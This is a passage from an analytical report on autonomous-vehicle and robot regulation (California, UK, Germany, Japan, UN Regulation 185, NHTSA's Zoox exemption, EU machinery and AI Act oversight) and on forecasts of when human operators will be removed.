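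California's rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so the department has considerable discretion. The testing rules give it ten business days to say whether an application contains the required documents, but set no deadline for judging them. A company could therefore finish its test miles in weeks and wait much longer for a permit.

To extend driverless testing to new conditions, a car company must drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver across the intended operating domain. For a change to a deployed service, it may drive the miles with or without a driver. Covington notes that even changing the days of operation can require a new application.

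### Opening California to lorries

Before April 2026, California did not allow companies to test or deploy autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The new rules allow freight lorries but still exclude several kinds of work, including household removals, oversize loads and bulk liquids. Driverless lorries may use only approved routes. They must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless those roads are on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

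The rules also allow public bodies or universities to run small driverless buses of up to 14,001 pounds, but still exclude larger ones. Carrying passengers adds the boarding and evacuation problems that metro operators have had to solve, although the rules don't give this as the reason for the exclusion.

The change in the law did not settle the dispute over lorry drivers' jobs. Covington reports that the California Teamsters promised legal action and that state and federal politicians promised to overturn the rules. Some of the design requirements may also conflict with federal authority over vehicle standards. A company planning its million miles has to allow for the rules changing before it finishes.

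### Who answers for an empty vehicle

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person in the driver's seat of a car that can drive itself but may need to hand back control. That person is not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself, but must respond to a request to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If no user-in-charge is needed, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems.

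A separate company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. It must have enough money and a good reputation. The regulator can fine it, require changes or suspend its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's.

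Under the Act, a vehicle doesn't count as driving itself if someone is watching it so they can intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot move a safety driver to a control room and call the vehicle autonomous. Remote staff can still help when the vehicle gets stuck, but its safety cannot depend on them spotting a hazard in time.

The vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average-driver standard used in most comparisons of robotaxi crashes, and harder to measure. Regulators will need to combine crash statistics with judgements about how such a driver would have behaved.

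The British government plans to bring the full licensing system into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward permits for pilot taxi and bus services without safety drivers to spring 2026, so companies can start small services before the full system is ready.

Under Germany's 2021 law, a remote "technical supervisor" must be able to switch off the vehicle's automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The vehicle does the driving. It must not follow an instruction that would endanger people, and must bring itself to a safe stop instead. The role resembles Waymo's remote assistance, but German law makes it compulsory.

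In Germany, a vehicle with federal approval still needs the responsible authority to separately approve the streets where it will run. The vehicle's keeper must insure it, including against claims involving the technical supervisor. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, so the job was harder to fill than California's remote assistant role.

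Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which consults the local mayor about passenger services. The company must appoint someone to supervise the vehicles, either aboard or from a control room, and must be able to send staff to an accident. The supervisor takes over the duties a driver would have after a breakdown or crash.

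### The United Nations rule

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted common requirements for automated driving. Without them, a company selling vehicles in several countries could have to prove the same driving system safe under different rules in each. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft technical regulation took roughly ten years to complete. The regulation relies on a safety case and sets no single score that every vehicle must reach.

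According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. They must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that their simulations are credible. After deployment, they must keep monitoring performance and record data that authorities can examine.

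The draft UN regulation on automated driving sets a standard close to Britain's. A system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses and lorries of all sizes among the vehicles covered.

Draft Regulation 185, one of the rules voted on in June, will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave them six months to do so. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

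Regulation 185 covers approval of the vehicle, but a country that accepts the approval may still use its traffic laws to decide where a company can run the vehicle and what remote staff the company needs. The regulation could spare a manufacturer from repeating much of its technical evidence, but a city service would still need permission to operate.

### The Zoox exemption

In the United States, federal standards govern how manufacturers build vehicles, while states mostly decide whether those vehicles can be used on the road. A Waymo car with ordinary controls can meet the federal standards even with nobody in the driver's seat. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or driver's mirrors, so it needed an exemption from standards written for cars with drivers.

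NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It waives parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. NHTSA accepted that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Zoox is well below the limit for now. Its demonstration fleet has 105 vehicles, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), and would have to grow nearly fiftyfold to reach the two-year total of 5,000. But Claims Journal (2025) reports that Zoox eventually wants its factory to build 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times the annual limit.

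The exemption also sets conditions on how the vehicles operate. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep all remote operators in the United States, and not sell the vehicles to the public. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

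These conditions give NHTSA more control over Zoox's driving system than it has over many others. Axios reports that the agency acknowledged its limited authority over autonomous vehicles. A company that keeps the steering wheel can avoid the exemption process, even if its software is worse. A safety driver cannot take over a vehicle that lacks manual controls, but the lack of controls is a poor guide to how often a driver would need to.

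NHTSA is planning changes to existing standards that could make individual exemptions unnecessary, according to its statement on its wider automated vehicle programme. It has also started work on standards for how well the vehicles drive. If the exemption changes take effect first, vehicles like Zoox's could lose the extra federal oversight before a driving standard replaces it.

### Autonomous machinery in the European Union

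The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It covers many machines used off the road, such as excavators and warehouse vehicles, but not approved road vehicles. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an area enclosed by protective barriers or sensors, or detect people and obstacles nearby. If the risks require it, the manufacturer must provide both.

The regulation also describes a "supervisory function", which must, where relevant, give a remote supervisor enough information to understand where the machine is, what it is doing and whether it is in danger. The supervisor can stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position, but the function cannot allow ordinary remote driving. The machine must not run when this function is inactive.

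The regulation defines supervision as non-permanent monitoring, so the supervisor need not watch continuously, but the machine must raise an alert when someone needs to intervene. This avoids relying on a person to watch a screen for rare faults, but it relies on the machine to detect that something is wrong, and a machine that doesn't detect a person may not alert the supervisor.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Someone must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Designers must also consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Act doesn't require the person overseeing the system to be beside the machine, so remote supervision can satisfy it.

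A stop button alone would probably not be enough. If an excavator's software mistakes a worker for a pile of soil, the supervisor needs a clear camera view and some reason to doubt the software in order to stop the excavator before the bucket moves. If the whole sequence takes one second, the machine has to prevent the injury itself. Human oversight is more useful for deciding whether to continue after an alert or change where the machine works.

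As passed in 2024, the AI Act applied Article 14, on human oversight, to AI safety components in machinery that needed independent assessment. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, so the machinery requirements apply first. The amended legislation may apply some AI duties through machinery law instead of directly, which would change the paperwork more than the need for a supervisor who can intervene.

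### Whether the law caused the delay

If companies are waiting only for legal permission, they will probably remove operators soon after a rule allows it. A long delay after that suggests they had another reason to keep them.

| Rule | When it opened | First service without staff aboard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, cars | April 2018 | Cruise in San Francisco, February 2022 | Nearly 4 years |
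| Texas, lorries | September 2017 | Aurora, May 2025 | Nearly 8 years |
| Japan, road services | April 2023 | Carts in Eiheiji, May 2023 | About 7 weeks |
| United States, Zoox demonstrations | August 2025 | Las Vegas, September 2025 | About 1 month |

The law was not the main cause of delay for cars in California or lorries in Texas. The California Code of Regulations allowed driverless testing from 1 April 2018, and Waymo had already made its first driverless trip in Texas by then. In Germany, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company MOIA was also still testing in Hamburg with safety drivers four years after the country's law took effect.

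The short gaps are harder to interpret. Japan's government had supported the Eiheiji project for years before changing the law, and the carts ran slowly along a former railway. Lawmakers may have changed the law when they knew a service was nearly ready. Similarly, Rio Tinto ran its first loaded ore train without a driver two months after accreditation, but it had spent years preparing the evidence.

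California's ban on heavy autonomous vehicles probably delayed the operator's removal by about one or two years, including the time needed to complete the new stages. Aurora launched driverless lorries in Texas eleven months before California would let any company begin testing them. The ban had been in place for more than a decade, but for most of that time no company was ready. The case that the law is the obstacle is stronger for California's tractor rule, because the state rejected a manufacturer's request to remove the operator.

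A company can also get permission to run driverless cars before it gets permission to charge for the rides. Waymo had driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022 but could not charge passengers for driverless rides there until August 2023. A company can keep testing in the meantime, but it has less income to pay for a larger fleet.

Legal uncertainty may cause delays that these dates don't show. Cruise sought a federal exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one, according to InsideEVs. The company still ran ordinary cars without drivers, so the lack of an exemption did not force it to keep operators in all its vehicles. But it may have discouraged Cruise from building a vehicle it could not be sure of using.

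The time from a complete application to a decision would be a better measure of regulatory delay. NHTSA published notice of Zoox's application in September 2025 (NHTSA, 2025) and granted it ten months later. Zoox was already carrying passengers for free without operators under its demonstration exemption, so most of that wait delayed its revenue rather than the removal of operators.

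## Past forecasts, and whether AI-controlled machines will follow the same pace

Companies and politicians have been predicting when driverless vehicles would arrive since at least the 1960s, and most of their dates were too early. That record is useful for judging companies' current forecasts, but less useful for machines controlled by general AI models, which learn to move from large numbers of examples and which companies hope to use in many different places.

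### Dates that have passed

In 1966 a US Department of Labor report quoted a railway vice president who expected computer-controlled trains without crews to be "possible within 5 to 10 years". Kelly, in *Is PTC a prelude to crewless trains?*, notes that a few such trains were already running. A 1963 report to the Secretary of Commerce listed some at several American power and chemical plants, and four automatic ore trains on six miles of track in Labrador. Crewless trains were therefore already possible on private industrial lines, but if the executive meant ordinary freight trains, his forecast has been wrong for fifty years.

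Boris Johnson's promise of driverless Tube trains was also vaguer than it sounded. In 2012, as mayor of London, he said that they could be running within a decade and that he would buy no more trains with drivers' cabs (BBC News, *Boris Johnson promises driverless Tube trains within 10 years*). In his manifesto, he promised only to move closer to trains that were "driverless (although not unmanned)", with a staff member always aboard (Nicholas, 2012, *Boris Johnson Launches Transport Manifesto*). Even if he had kept that promise, the Tube would still have been in attended operation.

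By October 2012, London Underground had ruled out testing driverless trains anywhere on its network, according to *Boris Johnson ditches driverless trains pledge* (Bienkov, 2012). *Driverless Tube Trains Shelved For At Least Another Decade* (Holdsworth, 2012) reported that London Underground expected to keep drivers until at least the 2020s, and that forecast was correct. A spokesperson for Ken Livingstone, Boris Johnson's election rival, was also correct in calling Johnson's plan for driverless trains a "fantasy project" in City AM's *Boris pledges to get rid of Tube drivers*.

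In 2016 BMW said it would have fully automated cars in production by 2021, and Ford promised them for ride-hailing by the same year, but neither company delivered them. By 2018 the car BMW planned for 2021 still had a steering wheel, which retracted slightly when the car drove itself. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

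| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US railway executive, 1966: crewless trains possible | 1971–76 | A few private lines had them by 1963; ordinary freight trains still have crews |
| Johnson, 2012: driverless Tube trains | 2022 | Missed |
| London Underground, 2012: drivers stay until at least the 2020s | 2020 | Met |
| Rio Tinto: AutoHaul operational | Early 2015 | Completed in December 2018 |
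| Ford, 2016: fully automated cars for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed |
| Press report, 2018: AutoHaul fully launched | End of 2018 | Met |
| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; Tesla had none |
| Musk, 2025: Tesla rides without monitors | End of 2025 | Three weeks late |
| Musk, July 2025: half of Americans might have access to them | End of 2025 | Missed; nobody had access |

Rio Tinto missed its own date for AutoHaul, its automated train system, by nearly four years. The forecast in the science magazine Undark, for the end of 2018, was much easier to make because the regulator had already approved the trains. The same article reported plans for automated passenger lines in Germany by 2021 and France by 2023. Whether those plans succeeded depends on whether "automated" includes trains with a driver.

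Musk's two forecasts for 2025 concerned the same software. He narrowly missed the date for the first rides but greatly overestimated how many people would have access. Transport Topics' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reports that only "a few" cars ran without monitors at first, and that Austin was the only city with the Robotaxi service. Seven months later, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

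These examples are not a random sample, because people remember bold forecasts that failed. But they suggest giving more weight to a forecast date if the machine is already running, the regulator has approved it and the promised step is small.

### What experts expect

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed people in the self-driving industry in 2021, 2023 and 2025. MOVEMNT reports that the latest survey, in January 2025, had 91 respondents: 43 from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia. They included engineering and product managers at start-ups and car companies, and some people from universities.

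McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that survey respondents expected robotaxis to operate on a large scale worldwide in 2030, a year later than in the 2023 survey. The expected date for private cars that drive themselves in cities moved from 2030 to 2032, and the date for viable driverless lorries moved from 2031 to 2032. However, McKinsey's report on the 2023 survey, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, had already given 2030 for robotaxis, so that date may not have changed.

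On average, expected dates slipped by two to three years between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, and by another one to two years in the 18 months after that. The typical date therefore moved back about as fast as time passed, or faster. Robotaxis were the exception, with a delay of a year at most. Many respondents had a commercial interest in the technology, so the repeated delays are more striking than the dates themselves.

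The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a broader panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the panel's first survey, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

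Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, forecasts that 35,000 robotaxis will have about 8% of the American market in 2030. At the same number of trips per car, the 20% share forecast by the panel would require about 88,000. Waymo had 3,000 cars in February 2026. If those were the industry's entire fleet, it would have to grow by about 65% a year to meet the bank's forecast and double every year to meet the panel's.

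Experts have underestimated some kinds of AI progress. The panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by 2030. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. Maths scores rise as soon as models improve, but robotaxi companies also have to build cars, get permits and find passengers.

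Two longer forecasts cannot be judged yet. In 2023, S&P Global Mobility expected no widespread use of autonomous vehicles for a decade. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. Waymo alone was in 14 cities by September 2026, so 40 cities looks achievable unless "large numbers" means many thousands of cars in each.

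### Targets still to be tested

| Target | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: 200 driverless lorries | End of 2026 | More than 20 new lorries built by late October |
| Kodiak: IKEA's Dallas to Houston loads without an observer | End of 2026 | Observer still aboard in October |
| Tesla: first Cybercabs sold to customers | End of 2026 | Tesla's own Cybercabs carrying paying passengers in Austin |
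| Tesla: some customers' cars work as robotaxis without supervision | About the second quarter of 2027 | Owners must still supervise |
| Musk: Tesla's software can drive anywhere in the world | End of 2027 | Robotaxis confined to parts of a few US cities |
| Aurora: 1,000 driverless lorries | End of 2027 | Depends on faster production |
| JR East: empty Shinkansen trains with no staff aboard | Fiscal 2029 | No published delay |
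| Aurora: 30,000 driverless lorries | 2030 | Goldman Sachs expects 25,000 from all companies |

Aurora's target for 2026 looks difficult to meet. Supply delays and component checks slowed assembly, and managers expected to reach their target assembly rate in early December, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). If Aurora had about 50 lorries at the end of October and built 20 a week throughout December, it would have about 140. It would need another 60 from November's production or from converting older lorries.

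Tesla could meet some of its targets without removing many drivers. The Cybercab is a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026) reports that the first buyers won't be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet yet, because the unsupervised software isn't available to customers. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating how Tesla decided that the car met federal standards.

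The target for customers' cars covers only areas where Tesla already runs robotaxis, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. These are mostly low-speed routes, on which Tesla had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September. Rhein-Zeitung's *Robotaxis* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in 2027, but that its availability would depend on regulators. This worldwide target will be hard to judge, because the claim will go untested in any country that refuses permission.

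### Machines with general learned controllers

Most self-driving systems have divided the work among separate programs that detect objects, combine sensor data and plan a path. In end-to-end driving, one large model learns the whole task from examples. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movement. Similar models could drive a car, move boxes around a warehouse or control a humanoid robot.

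Most experts in McKinsey's 2025 survey expected developers to combine learned models with conventional software. Only 22% thought purely end-to-end systems would dominate, and fewer than 10% expected this for automation above Level 3. In a combined system, the learned model might propose a path, and conventional software would check it before the car moved.

That arrangement resembles how railways separate driving from protection, but the protection is weaker. A program that checks a car's path can reject a path that would hit a known object. However, if the sensors or the software interpreting them miss a pedestrian, both the model and the checker may treat the road as empty.

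### The case that the record carries over

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new AI methods spread slowly into work where mistakes are dangerous. A model may become capable quickly, but people still have to come to trust it separately in each domain, and organisations and laws take time to adapt. On this view, general models will take about as long to be adopted as earlier systems did.

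Railways provide good evidence that removing human operators takes more than a capable controller. A former manager at the American freight railway CSX told Undark that one train could carry up to 300 lorry loads across the country with seven two-person crews. That is about 21 loads for each crew member, so removing the last two people from the cab saves little per load. Unions also kept firemen, who had fed the boilers of steam locomotives, on American trains for more than two decades after diesel replaced steam.

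Companies have also had to build trust in autonomous road vehicles separately for each domain. Kodiak, for example, still uses observers on motorways, and Waymo was late to expand onto them.

But railways were slow to automate partly because their equipment lasts forty years. A company can update a robot's software overnight, and a warehouse may replace its machines far more often than a metro replaces its trains. Unless a general model needs expensive changes to the building or machine, it should avoid much of the delay that kept drivers on old metro lines.

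### The case for a shorter wait

Each new city should need less supervised driving if a model can apply what it learned in earlier ones. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested this in a simulator. They trained a model to imitate human drivers in Boston, then ran it in simulated Singapore, where traffic drives on the left and road layouts differ. Without further training, it reached its destination in 42% of test scenarios.

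The researchers then gave the model a map of Singapore, the speed limits and a rough idea of traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers. They trained the model in simulation, filling the map with cars controlled by copies of it. The model gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. It was also penalised for driving too differently from its Boston version, which kept it from learning strange but effective manoeuvres. Its success rate rose to over 90%, and its driving became more like that of people in Singapore.

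This suggests that much of the skill carries over and that practice on a map can supply some of the rest. It does not come close to showing that the car could run unattended. Each test scenario lasted nine seconds, so an hour of driving would contain 400 of them. A model that succeeded 99.9% of the time would fail about once every two and a half hours, although some failures would only mean not reaching the goal in time. The simulator also did not require the model to recognise real objects from camera images.

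Even if a model's driving skill transfers to a new city, the proof that it is safe may not transfer as easily. The company still has to persuade itself, and often a regulator, that the model is safe there, and crash records from other cities are only partial evidence. Wang and colleagues themselves describe expansion as gradual and "city-by-city". The shorter wait that analysts expect in Detroit supports the view that better software speeds up expansion, but Waymo has also gained staff, money and public familiarity since Phoenix, so software may not be the main reason.

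### The case for a longer wait

Human operators could stay longer in general-purpose machines because developers cannot list everything such a machine might have to do. Developers of a robotaxi can at least confine it to mapped streets. If passengers can also give the robotaxi instructions in their own words, the range of possible situations becomes much larger.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) tried to construct a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a simulated car. They judged existing approaches to such safety cases unsuitable because they did not cover hazards from users' instructions. They give the example of a passenger who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. The car has to understand the instruction, recognise the danger and refuse.

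They listed what the system should do and considered how each function could fail in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They then divided the claim that the car is safe into smaller claims that, in each situation, it rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. It has to do both, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless.

The method gives developers a list of claims to test, but its nine situations cannot cover everything a passenger might say. "Follow that ambulance" could be reasonable or dangerous depending on the traffic. The safety case also applies only to a simulator in which cars and pedestrians behave randomly, so it does not show that the system is safe on a road. Musk made a similar point about general-purpose machines in January 2026, when he wrote that real-world AI for Tesla's humanoid robot would be "100X harder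 than cars".

A company can reduce this problem by limiting the instructions the machine accepts. A robotaxi could let passengers choose a destination or ask it to pull over, and ignore all other requests. A warehouse could restrict a robot to a few tasks in one aisle. This would shorten the wait, but the machine would be much more limited than the one the company set out to build.

### From cages to humanoid robots

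Machines can work without an operator even when nobody trusts their controllers around people, as factory robots have done. For decades, manufacturers put robot arms behind fences with gates that cut the power when opened. The arms could work unattended because the fences kept people out of their reach, just as tunnels and platform doors keep people away from metro trains.

Later systems let people come closer. In some, a scanner slows or stops the robot's arm as someone approaches. If the robot takes half a second to react and stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second will cover 0.8 metres, so the scanner has to detect them from farther away than that. In others, the robot can touch people, but its speed and force are too low to cause serious injury.

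The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, incorporated the existing force and pressure limits, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on robot law. It also replaced "cobot", the usual name for a robot that works beside people, with "collaborative applications". The new term emphasizes how a factory uses the robot. A robot arm that is harmless carrying a sponge may be dangerous carrying a knife, so a safety assessment for one job doesn't automatically cover another.

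This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since each use needs its own assessment. It also weakens the argument that learned controllers must lead to longer waits. If a fence, scanner or force limit works regardless of what the controller commands, engineers don't need to prove that the controller itself is safe.

Balancing robots are harder to protect in this way. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes can hold it still, but a two-legged robot may fall over. If a 70 kg humanoid falls so that its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than 1,500 times the energy of an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg travelling at 0.25 metres per second. Limiting the speed of the robot's hands doesn't reduce that energy. The software that keeps the robot upright becomes part of the safety system, so engineers can't simply cut the power when they distrust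 the software.

Existing standards do not fully cover industrial robots that move around and balance. BSI, Britain's standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots moving around, while the standard for driverless warehouse trucks excludes balancing machines. Another standard covers personal-care robots but not industrial ones. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, adds that existing rules do not account for people who are not trained to work with robots.

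In July 2025, an international group began work on a standard for balancing robots, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft, which national experts are still reviewing. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a shop or home. A separate part will cover how companies fit the robots into particular workplaces.

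China's 2026 humanoid standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice certifies the workplace and the task, according to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*. If the Chinese approach proves reliable, a robot could keep its approval when it moves to another factory, which would shorten the wait. But a test of general competence may miss a hazard specific to one building, and the accident record is still too short to show whether it does.

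### What would favour each position

For driverless cars, the best test is how long the same company takes to remove operators in unfamiliar places. Waymo plans to expand to London, Munich and Tokyo. If it removes operators about a year after supervised driving begins in each city, even though traffic drives on the left in London and Tokyo, that would suggest the wait is shrinking. The evidence would be stronger if a new company using a similar model were equally quick. Waits of around three years, as in Phoenix, would suggest that a company still has to show separately that its cars are ready for each domain, unless Waymo was only waiting for a permit.

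For robots, the comparison should use the same machine and task. Suppose two groups of identical wheeled robots move boxes in the same warehouse, one with conventional software and the other with a general learned model. If both could work without a human monitor after a similar trial, past experience would be a good guide to the learned model. If the learned model needed less time and then moved to other tasks with only short checks, the wait would be shrinking. If it still needed a monitor or a fence years after the conventional version had stopped needing either, the likely reason would be that it is harder to prove safe. Comparing a humanoid with a wheeled robot would not answer the question, since the humanoid might need a fence only because it can fall over.
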